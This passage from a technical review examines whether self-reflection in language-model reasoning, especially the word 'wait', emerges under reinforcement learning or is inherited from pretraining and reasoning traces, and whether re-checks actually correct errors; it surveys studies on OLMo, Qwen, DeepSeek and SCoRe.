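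Liu and colleagues also saw more reflection at higher sampling temperatures. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 2% chance of starting a re-check and a 98% chance of continuing with a single alternative. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, so the chance of a re-check drops to about 0.04%. Measuring the base rate at a low temperature can therefore miss a habit that would appear regularly during training, which usually samples at a temperature near 1.

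The effect can reverse in a trained model. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found that the Olmo 3 base model wrote "wait" about 5 times per thousand tokens at temperatures of both 1.0 and 0.6. In the version trained by reinforcement learning, the rate was about 12 at 1.0 and 76 at 0.6, so the measured increase was about 2.5-fold or 15-fold, depending only on the temperature.

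How often a model reflects also depends on the text it has just read. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in about 0.6% of cases when answering MATH questions. When they gave it the start of a solution by a fine-tuned reasoning model, cut off just before that model reflected, the rate rose to 18.6%. The borrowed text may have supplied a style to imitate as well as an occasion to reflect. But even a rate of 0.6% would give reinforcement learning some examples to reinforce, since about one in eleven groups of 16 responses would contain at least one.

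### Planting errors during pretraining

To test whether a model corrects mistakes, rather than just using the vocabulary of correction, an experimenter needs to know where the mistake is. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI planted the errors deliberately. For most tasks, they had a stronger language model add small errors in arithmetic or logic to a correct worked solution, so that it led to a wrong answer. They then added the word "Wait," and let the model under test continue. A second test used the model's own failed solutions instead.

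They ran both tests on 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The six problem sets covered mathematics, code, logic and trivia. A response counted as explicit reflection if it acknowledged the error, even if the final answer was wrong. They scored correction separately, and it required the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 judged which responses contained explicit reflection. According to human labels, at least 95% of the responses it flagged were correctly flagged, but it found only 61% to 76% of the responses with explicit reflection, so the reported rates of explicit reflection are probably too low.

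Both abilities grew with more pretraining. With planted errors, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute averaged 0.76 across the tasks, and for explicit reflection it ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. The 7-billion-parameter model could already respond to a counting mistake with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" after 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its full pretraining.

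The models had more trouble with their own errors. Explicit reflection still rose with compute (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88), but accuracy rose less consistently (0.09 to 0.69). The checkpoints got better at flagging their mistakes without getting equally good at repairing them. The questions were also hard by design, because the researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had failed.

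The paper's headline figures use a much lower threshold. They count a combination of checkpoint and problem set as a success if the model recovered from an error at least once. Of the 240 combinations (40 checkpoints and six problem sets), 231 included a recovery from a planted error and 154 (64%) included a recovery from one of the model's own. One of the sets with planted errors contains 9,070 items, so a single lucky answer there would have been enough. The paper describes the 64% as a share of "task attempts", but it is a share of combinations.

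A more serious limitation is that the experimenters wrote the "Wait,". The researchers checked how much this mattered on a set of grade-school word problems. Without the trigger, later checkpoints still recovered more often, but mostly by reaching the right answer without mentioning the error. With it, accuracy followed a simple weighted average:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Here e is the share of responses that explicitly reflect, a is accuracy when the prompt says "Wait, I made a mistake", and b is the rate at which the model recovers without that trigger and without explicitly reflecting. If a model reflects 40% of the time, with a at 50% and b at 5%, it will get 23% right. When these models did acknowledge an error, they were about as accurate as when the prompt told them there was one.

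Pretraining can teach a model to continue sensibly after "Wait,", but reinforcement learning also requires the model to start a re-check by itself. The finished OLMo 2 base model with 7 billion parameters seldom starts one with "wait". Kou and colleagues counted 0.16 uses of the word per thousand tokens, about a thirtieth of the rate in Olmo 3.

### Giving Llama the habits it lacked

Finding a habit in a base model does not show that later training depends on it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested for this dependence by changing the starting model. The task was Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, they can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

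Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B received identical reinforcement learning for 250 steps, with 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at 30%. Before this training, the base Qwen model already checked its work and backtracked (dropped a failing approach for another) more than Llama did. It also did so more than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over twenty times its size, so scale alone does not produce these habits.

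The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions under instructions to use particular habits. Five of the seven main sets contained backtracking, alone or with other habits, and the other two were controls with no reasoning. In a further variant, the solutions showed all the habits but every answer was wrong.

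| Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning | Countdown result afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| No priming | About 30% |
| Solutions with backtracking and other habits | Matched or exceeded unprimed Qwen |
| The same habits, but only wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of equal length | About 30–35% |

The wrong answers rule out exposure to correct solutions as the reason Llama improved, and the placeholder text rules out extra length alone. Empty examples even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits it already had.

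The model was first primed with Claude's demonstrations of all four habits that the researchers tracked. Reinforcement learning then made backtracking and verification more frequent, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target declined. Imitation can explain how the model picked up the four habits, but not why reinforcement learning made two of them more common and the others less common.

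For Llama on this game, training on examples of backtracking and then rewarding correct answers was enough to produce a large gain. The evidence that such habits are necessary is weaker. Unprimed Llama did not develop them within 250 steps at four samples per question, but it might have with a longer run or more samples. The priming examples also taught more than a general habit of checking, since even those with wrong answers showed how to search through combinations of numbers in this game.

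A second experiment partly addressed that problem by avoiding Countdown examples. Gandhi and colleagues took documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and sorted them by whether they showed the habits. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, with instructions to include the habits when rewriting the documents that showed them. The researchers then continued pretraining separate copies of Llama on each 8.3-million-token set. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the set with the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the control model improved little.

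That is very little text by pretraining standards. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture contains more than 200 times as much from a single reasoning model, QwQ, though mixed with far more other text. A modest amount of such text in an undisclosed data mixture could determine whether a habit later seems to emerge.

### Ten base models under one recipe

Results from two models on one game may not generalise. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran zero RL on ten base models, using GRPO and about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0, with no format reward, so this is a cleaner test of outcome reward than most. They used GPT-4o to label habits in the models' responses to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

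| Base model | Average accuracy on mathematics | Change in habits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | Verification and listing of cases rose three- to fourfold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | Verification and listing of cases rose three- to fourfold |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | Mainly more subgoals, with some growth in verification |
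| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Frequent from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Frequent from the start, little change |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% → 18.6% | Rare throughout |

Responses became longer in nine of the ten models, but the extra length did not always contain more checking. The larger Qwen models gained about 15 points with little change in their habits. Mistral-7B-v0.1 wrote longer responses partly because it drifted into incoherent text in several languages until it hit the length limit, which could be mistaken for deeper thinking if response length were the only measure.

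The results also qualify Gandhi and colleagues' account. Llama-3.1-8B began to verify more without any priming, so a high initial rate of checking is not required, although this model is larger than Llama-3.2-3B and was trained on different problems. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning, it developed less verification and reached lower accuracy than when they started from the base model. This fits DeepSeek's suspicion that demonstrations can limit exploration, at least when they contain little checking.

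Mistral-Small-24B offers the best evidence here that training produced a new behaviour. Before training it already solved 43.6% of the problems in MATH-500, so its lack of verification was not simply a failure to answer. One printed example shows full self-correction, in which the trained model substitutes its solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, tries another possibility and gets the right answer. Kou and colleagues also found that the trained model used "wait", the best-known marker of self-correction, fewer than 0.01 times per thousand tokens.

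Keyword counts and model judges can give very different results. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, the count of seven reflective keywords stayed low and flat throughout training, while GPT-4o's labels showed a clear rise in reasoning habits. When the researchers read the responses, they found checks that used none of the keywords. But a judge's label does not guarantee that the model corrected an error. In the paper's example of backtracking, DeepSeek-Math-7B's numbers fail a condition, a second attempt also fails, and the model then gives the answer it had before the check, which happens to be right.

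An automated judge can even get the direction of a change wrong. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from Olmo 3, and weighted them to estimate how often the model revised something. Based on the experts' labels, the rate rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% after reinforcement learning. Based on one automated judge's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the judge labelled sentences from the base model as revisions when the experts did not. That judge was a small model, and a second judge's labels showed the same trend as the experts'. Still, studies that rely on a single judge could overstate how much self-correction a base model had.

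### Does making a rare habit reliable count as emergence?

A proponent of emergence can accept that base models sometimes correct themselves and still think reinforcement learning does something important. A model that rechecks its work in 0.6% of cases, often to no effect, is of little use to anyone who needs correct answers. If training makes rechecks frequent and places them where errors occur, the model gains a practical ability it lacked before. Liu and colleagues, who questioned the aha moment, describe training similarly, as turning superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection.

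There is some evidence that reinforcement learning improves the timing of attempts to self-correct. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions and recorded whether Olmo 3 wrote "wait" within two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% after correct steps. The model wrote "wait" more often in both cases, but the increase was much larger after an error.

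*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced a small number of a base model's tokens with those chosen by a version trained with reinforcement learning, and recovered most of the gain in accuracy. Adding reflective words by fixed rules did not have the same effect, even though it raised the use of "wait" well above the base model's 0.3 per response. Where a re-check occurs seems to matter more than how many there are. But the successful replacements also changed many words unrelated to reflection, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the benefit came from better-timed checking.

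On this defence, reward amplifies self-correction that was already present and also improves its timing. Zeng and colleagues make the stronger claim that reflection emerged "from scratch" in Mistral-Small-24B. To support that, they would need to search the base model much more closely, because a reflection rate of 0.5% would look close to zero on a chart but still give reinforcement learning plenty to amplify.

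## Which stage of training supplies the language of reflection?

Mistral-Small-24B learned to check its answers while rarely writing "wait", so a habit and the words that usually accompany it can have separate origins. The words are much easier to trace because a program can count them without deciding what qualifies as a correction. Kou and colleagues traced "wait" through 120 released or finished models, plus intermediate checkpoints of several, by sampling answers to mathematics problems. They borrowed the method from historical linguistics, treating successive versions of a model like texts from successive periods.

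### One word in 120 models

Kou and colleagues treat the word "wait", in any spelling, as absent if it occurs less than once in 20,000 tokens of output (0.05 per thousand). Models that learned from reasoning traces typically use it about 70 times as often as that.

A reinforcement learning run counted as having introduced the word only if the base model was below the threshold and the trained model was at or above it, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above the base model's. The researchers fixed this rule before they evaluated other groups' released models. After some of those models scored far below their published accuracy, the researchers added a rule that a released model counted only if it reached at least half of its published score and finished more than 80% of its responses. Rules added midway deserve some suspicion, but this one made little difference. When it was applied,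 17 of 18 zero RL runs stayed without the word, compared with 22 of 23 when it was not.

| Training history | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
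| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

The 18 zero RL runs raised MATH-500 scores by a median of 42.9 points, according to Kou and colleagues (the scores they list give 41.4 for all 18 runs, and 42.9 without the one exception). Some of that gain comes from the prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's template and 50.4% with SimpleRL-Zoo's. Leaked test questions may also have helped, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* found Qwen2.5 models susceptible to contamination on common mathematics benchmarks. But the finding about the word "wait" doesn't depend on the exact size of the gains. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B finished at 91.4% and wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens.

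Other phrases did not take its place, at least in the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math. Their list of phrases that can introduce a revision included "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", but when the trained models began a sentence with one of the listed phrases, it was "however" more than 99% of the time.

Models that share a base give the most informative comparison, because their size, architecture and pretraining are the same. Three zero RL models trained from Qwen2.5-32B (Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and SimpleRL-Zoo) write "wait" fewer than 0.01 times per thousand tokens. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the same base on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning, and the resulting model writes it 3.25 times. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba fine-tuned on undisclosed data before applying reinforcement learning, writes it 4.42 times.

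This also makes it less likely that "wait" contributed much to the rise in hesitation words in Kuaishou's SRPO run, which started from the same base model.

A model can do well on MATH-500 without the word. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 91.4%, and the model fine-tuned on R1's samples scored 89.5%. But on the harder AIME 2024, Guo and colleagues report 72.6% for the fine-tuned model and only 47.0% for their zero RL model from the same base. The fine-tuned model evidently learned something useful from the samples, but they contained complete solutions as well as a style of writing, so we can infer little from the gap about the value of the word.

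NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B was the only fine-tuned model that did not adopt "wait". It begins sentences with "but" or "perhaps" instead. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that models copy whichever openers their training traces contain.

The evidence on zero RL is narrow because all but one of the 18 runs started from Alibaba's Qwen models. Runs from Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B failed the accuracy rule, which left Mistral-Small-24B as the only other base. That model produced "wait" 7 times in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after its final answer, and the rest were in garbled text.

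### The run that acquired the word

The exception is Qwen3-4B-Base trained with General-Reasoner, a published recipe for improving reasoning across many subjects. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per thousand tokens, an increase of more than a hundredfold. Most of these uses opened a sentence and introduced a correction, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 79.0%, one of the smallest gains of the 18 runs.

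The rate varied with the sampling settings but stayed above the threshold. It was 0.37 at a temperature of 0.6, and between 0.14 and 0.18 in three repeats with different random seeds.

The recipe alone does not explain this. General-Reasoner models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B never used the word in the sampled responses, and one trained from Qwen3-14B-Base used it 0.04 times per thousand tokens, just under the threshold. The base model alone does not explain it either. When Kou and colleagues applied their own GRPO recipe to Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 after 100 and 200 steps, then fell to 0.03 by step 400, so stopping at step 200 might have given them a second exception.

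They hypothesize that the word was latent in the base model. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes a pretraining stage with more reasoning and synthetic data than before, though it is unclear whether this included reasoning traces.

The base rates also favour amplification. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote "wait" about 0.002 times per thousand tokens under General-Reasoner's settings and 0.02 times under those of Kou and colleagues. If a training run sampled 500,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each, the word would appear about 1,000 times at the lower rate and about 10,000 times at the higher rate. Not every use would be a re-check, but the samples would already contain the word for reinforcement learning to amplify.

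The same reasoning applies to the base models whose samples contained no uses of the word. A word that appears once in 434,190 tokens on average has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of that size, so some of these models may use it as often as Qwen3-4B-Base does. The other 17 runs show that reinforcement learning usually leaves such a rare word rare, but not that it had nothing to amplify.

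Even in the exceptional run, the final rate was about a twelfth of the median for models fine-tuned on traces. Reinforcement learning can apparently bring the word into noticeable use, but in these experiments imitation had a much larger and far more reliable effect.

### Mid-training in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so we can see when the model began to write "wait" often. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote it 0.04 times per thousand tokens at the end of pretraining, 4.03 times after mid-training, and 4.94 times after the final stage on long documents. The hundredfold increase came during mid-training, for which Ettinger and colleagues had added reasoning traces from QwQ and Gemini.

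The model's new rate of "wait" is close to QwQ-32B's but much higher than the word's likely frequency in the mid-training data. Thinking text made up a little over 8% of that data. If this text contained "wait" as often as QwQ-32B's answers do, and the rest of the data hardly contained it, the average would be about 0.35 per thousand tokens. The model writes "wait" more than ten times as often when it solves mathematics problems, probably because it learned to write like a reasoning trace when given a problem, rather than to use the word more in general.

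How often the word appears depends heavily on the setting. The same base model wrote "wait" 4.62 times per thousand tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 0.03 times per thousand on science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, whose standard prompt begins with five worked examples. Those examples may have set a different style, though the change of subject could also have mattered.

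Two things complicate the comparison between stages. The model solved 0.1% of MATH-500 before mid-training and 35.7% afterwards, so "wait" may have been rare at first partly because the model barely produced solutions to interrupt. That can't be the whole explanation, because several Qwen2.5 base models solve many of these problems without using the word. Also, not every "wait" is a reflection. Expert annotators judged 2 of 27 uses from pretraining checkpoints to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 after mid-training. If those shares hold for the rates above, reflective uses still increased several hundredfold, but the samples are too small for a precise figure.

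Kou and colleagues describe the evidence as observational. It shows that "wait" arrived during mid-training but not which documents introduced it, and that stage also brought in more mathematics and code. Repeating mid-training without the reasoning traces would test the explanation directly. Two other base models fit the pattern. MiMo-7B-Base, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and SmolLM3-3B-Base, from Hugging Face, both had reasoning data in their training mixtures, and they write "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per thousand tokens. All four Qwen3.5 base models that the researchers tested also write it, between 0.93 and 1.96 times per thousand tokens. Base models that don't write "wait" may be getting harder to find, which will make it harder to repeat the zero RL comparison on current models.

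The word was already in use before reinforcement learning, which made it more frequent in both runs. In the released Olmo 3 RL-Zero run, the rate rose from 4.9 uses per thousand tokens to 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4 by the end. In MiMo's zero RL run, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

Olmo 3 also came to use "wait" differently. On one problem, the base model wrote it 10 times in 2,162 tokens, and the final model wrote it 36 times in 2,764. The base model asked "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model also wrote statements such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which don't question anything. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became nearly twice as common relative to all uses of the word. GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit, so it can reinforce these repetitions along with useful checks. Olmo 3 remained much more likely to write "wait" after a planted error than after correct steps,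 so the word had not become meaningless.

### The same word under different recipes

Rewarding correct answers did not always produce the increase seen in Olmo 3. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe, which also used an outcome reward but had no penalty for drifting from the reference model. The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step of the released run. A large number of unfinished responses could distort this comparison, but the contrast is similar when only finished responses are counted (0.93 against 1.70). With a small drift penalty added, the rate was 0.97 times its starting value for all responses and 1.13 times for finished ones, which the researchers class as undetermined.

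The base model's training data does not determine what happens to an inherited word. The recipes differ in more than one respect, and the experiment does not show which difference was responsible.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which does not use "wait", on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". They then applied their GRPO recipe for 400 steps. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more common.

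The model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per thousand tokens after fine-tuning, but not once in more than 3 million tokens after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, while the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

That drop in length suggests an alternative explanation. Responses had a limit of 3,072 tokens, and 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses reached it and earned nothing. Training therefore favoured shorter responses, and "wait" might have disappeared simply because it was common in long ones. The researchers ran several checks:

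| Check | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original run, all responses | 7.52 | 0 |
| Original run, finished responses only | 6.91 | 0 |
| 64 seed solutions instead of 512 | 1.60 | Below 0.01 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens, finished responses only | 7.45 | Below 0.01 |

They conclude that length was not the cause and that training penalised the word itself. Their checks make length unlikely to be the only cause, but they did not remove the pressure to be brief. Even with the longer limit, 23.3% of responses reached the limit at the start of reinforcement learning, and with 64 seed solutions 18.5% did. Counting only finished responses does not remove any effect the limit had during training.

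To test whether any planted opener would disappear, the researchers repeated the experiment with "Next," in place of "Wait,". After reinforcement learning, "Next," appeared at about 12% of its initial rate, so training removed most of a neutral filler too, though less thoroughly than it removed "Wait,". With the longer limit, the "Next," version reached 66.6% accuracy, close to the 68.2% of the "Wait," version, so the gain didn't depend on learning "Wait," first.

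This seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, in which Llama learned to backtrack from demonstrations and reinforcement learning then made backtracking more frequent. But their demonstrations showed a method of searching for an answer. The 512 solutions here were short and correct, with "Wait," at the start of sentences, so they taught the model to write the word but gave it few examples of using the word to correct an error. Writing "Wait," without correcting anything has no obvious way to help the model succeed, and if the word was more common in responses that rambled or got stuck in loops, training would make it less frequent. The fine-tuned model got stuck in loops in at least 15% of its responses.

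On this reading, Olmo 3's "wait" persisted because the model learned it along with working habits from a large body of reasoning traces. That would explain why the word can persist after mid-training but disappear after light fine-tuning. Kou and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they regard the separate roles of source and recipe as an open question. The two cases also differ in base model, model size and amount of data.

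### What DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from

The study's reinforcement learning runs cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained on English mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that made "wait" famous, is about 20 times the size of the largest. It might be a real exception, but the raw counts that Guo and colleagues published don't show whether its early rate was above or below 0.05. Liu and colleagues found that its base model could produce the word.

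Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from only web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. However, they had noticed that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. They say they did not deliberately add such answers in the final "cooldown" phase of pretraining, which corresponds most closely to mid-training in Olmo 3.

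They also write that the mathematics and code in the data had exposed the model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They say this exposure enabled the base model to generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select and improve the good ones. This explanation is close to the amplification account, and it comes from the team whose paper did most to popularise the idea of emergence.

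Outsiders cannot check these statements because DeepSeek has not released the data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a more general company statement that mentions proprietary datasets licensed from other firms. That statement may not describe V3-Base, and it would be consistent with the paper if the licensed datasets were e-books, but it leaves the exact sources uncertain.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model would have been trained on AI-generated text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without such copying. Science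 News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* pointed out that the web data might still explain why the base model was already good at guessing answers.

The dates give another reason to doubt that OpenAI's answers supplied the habit of reflection. Guo and colleagues give July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's knowledge, two months before OpenAI released o1. If that date is right, the answers on those web pages came from ordinary chat models. In the same document, they report that such models rarely reflect or backtrack, and that GPT-4o averaged only 711 tokens on competition problems. Chat models' answers could have taught V3-Base a lot of mathematics, but people thinking aloud on forums are a more likely source of the word "wait".

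DeepSeek addressed the concern experimentally by running zero RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model too old to have been trained on traces from o1 or later reasoning models. But this run cannot show what V3-Base was trained on, because the two models had different training data.

The run's result also supports less than Guo and colleagues claim. They conclude that a model can develop "advanced reasoning strategies" through large-scale reinforcement learning, but they report only scores, and none for the base model itself. Scores can rise without any visible language of reflection. When Kou and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the successor to the model DeepSeek used, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 16.9% to 76.0%, but the final model never wrote "wait" in the sampled responses.

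The control is therefore weak evidence about where R1-Zero's reflective language came from. Counting "wait" in V3-Base's output would be better evidence, and this is possible because the model's weights are public. If V3-Base uses the word as rarely as Qwen3-4B-Base did under General-Reasoner's settings, about 1.3 million tokens of output would give a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

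## Does the reflection correct mistakes?

Counting "wait" in DeepSeek-V3-Base would help to show where R1-Zero's vocabulary came from, but not whether a re-check ever rescued an answer. To find that out, we have to compare the answers before and after the re-check. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model gets right with its first answer. The repair rate *r* is the share of wrong first answers that the re-check makes right, and the damage rate *d* is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. The final answer is right if the model was right and kept its answer, or was wrong and repaired it:

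final accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r = r + a(1 − r − d)

Suppose a re-check corrects 30% of wrong answers (r = 0.3) and changes 10% of right answers to wrong ones (d = 0.1). A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 60%, one that starts at 75% stays there, and one that starts at 90% drops to 84%. The break-even point is r/(r + d), which is 75% here, so the same re-check can help a weak model and harm a strong one even though r is three times d.

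Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, use this formula to point out a side effect of outcome reward, which is that the pressure to avoid errors weakens as a model gets better at correcting them. With these rates, a response earns the reward 90% of the time if its first answer is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. A right first answer therefore adds only 0.6 of a reward on average.

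By the same formula, raising r by one point adds 1 − a points to final accuracy, while lowering d by one point adds a points. At a first-answer accuracy of 80%, a one-point reduction in damage therefore adds four times as much as a one-point increase in repairs, so outcome reward increasingly favours leaving answers alone as a model improves. This assumes that r and d stay fixed as a changes, but the errors that remain in a stronger model are probably harder to repair.

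### Training a second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their mistakes in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), before DeepSeek published R1-Zero. The models answered a question, read an instruction saying that there might be an error, and answered again. Comparing the two answers measures correction without having to decide which phrases count as reflection. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of MATH problems right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and replaced 30% of its right answers with wrong ones.

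The researchers first rewarded only the correctness of the second answer. Both answers improved, but the second did not gain on the first, and the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases. The researchers explain that, on the training problems, a model earns as much reward by getting the first answer right and keeping it as by learning to correct a wrong one.

Their method, SCoRe, discourages that solution. Its first stage rewards the second answer but penalises the model if its first answers drift from those it gave before training, so there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

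| Model and test | First answers right | Repair rate | Damage rate | Second answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, before training | 52.6% | 10% | 30% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuned on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 11% | 7% | 54.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 15% | 2% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval (code), before training | 53.7% | 17% | 9% | 56.7% |
| SCoRe | 52.4% | 32% | 6% | 64.6% |

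In mathematics, the main change was that the model stopped spoiling right answers. In code, the repair rate nearly doubled.

SCoRe's bonus rewards correction directly, so SCoRe is not an example of self-correction from outcome reward alone. Without the bonus, the second attempt on MATH added 2.6 points instead of 4.4. A model trained only on single attempts lost 2.4 points when asked to revise, compared with 11.2 before training, so ordinary reinforcement learning had made revision less harmful without any practice at it. The early failure doesn't rule out self-correction within a single long response, where the model can choose when to re-check.

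Lin and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. The model answers from a sample of frames, then decides whether to retrieve more frames and answer again. Reinforcement learning left the accuracy of its first answers on LongVideoBench almost unchanged (58.3% before, 57.9% after) but raised final accuracy from 57.6% to 61.2%. The discount on first answers would lead to this pattern, but the reward also included a bonus for corrections, which would push in the same direction.

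Reflection may have improved here because the video model could retrieve new frames. It repaired about 27% of its wrong answers when it did so, but only 6.2% when it re-examined the same frames. The model chose which questions to retrieve frames for, so the comparison is not controlled. But a model solving a mathematics problem without tools can only re-examine the information it already has.

### Most re-checks confirm the first answer

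Liu and colleagues found reflective phrases in base models before any reinforcement learning, but these reflections did not necessarily lead to correct answers. They call this superficial self-reflection. Training might remove this weakness, so we also need to know what reflection does in trained models.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every line that stated a possible final answer, and counted the text between two such answers as a reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 answers they reviewed. More than 90% of reflections kept a right answer or repeated a wrong one, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5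 points of accuracy.

The 2% counts all reflections, including those on answers that were already right, so it is not the rate at which reflection repairs wrong answers. The method also leaves out corrections made before the first complete answer. If a model fixes a sign error halfway through its algebra, the method attributes the benefit to the first answer.

This matters for the comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Both models had already learned from reasoning traces, so these were not zero RL runs. Better correction before the first answer could account for some of the gain in first-answer accuracy. Later reflection may also have become slightly better at correcting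 mistakes. For example, if first-answer accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, and reflection adds 2 points each time without making any correct answers wrong, the share of wrong first answers it corrects rises from 5% to just over 6%.

Still, re-checks after an answer do appear to help a little, because accuracy fell when Kang and colleagues removed them. They stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a first answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 30% fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. This is close to the test missing from DeepSeek's paper, which would measure how a trained model performs without its re-checks. But the detector's mistakes affect the result, and Qwen3-8B learned from another model's reasoning, so R1-Zero might depend on re-checks more or less than Qwen3-8B does.

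Their fine-tuning experiments suggest that training on reflective text can raise accuracy without teaching a model to correct its errors. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on sets of solutions cut off after one to six stated answers, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on solutions with six answers improved accuracy by about 4 points more than training on solutions with one, but nearly all of that difference came from better first answers. Changing the share of solutions that contained a successful correction, from none to all, made no clear difference to the models' ability to correct themselves. After a wrong answer, the next one was right only 4% to 6% of the time. The researchers suggest that re-checks help by exposing a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

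Re-checking can also introduce mistakes. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reports "oops moments" from zero RL on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, in which the model reaches a right answer, re-checks it and replaces it with a wrong one. In one example, the model writes "Wait, let me double check", adds a condition about graphs that is not in the question, and changes its answer to 15. In another, a passage beginning "However, re-examining the problem" leads it to a wrong answer of 17. The team calls these moments prevalent, but examples alone can't show whether re-checking replaces right answers more often than it corrects wrong ones. The released DAPO model almost never writes "wait", so a search for that word would probably miss most cases of either kind.

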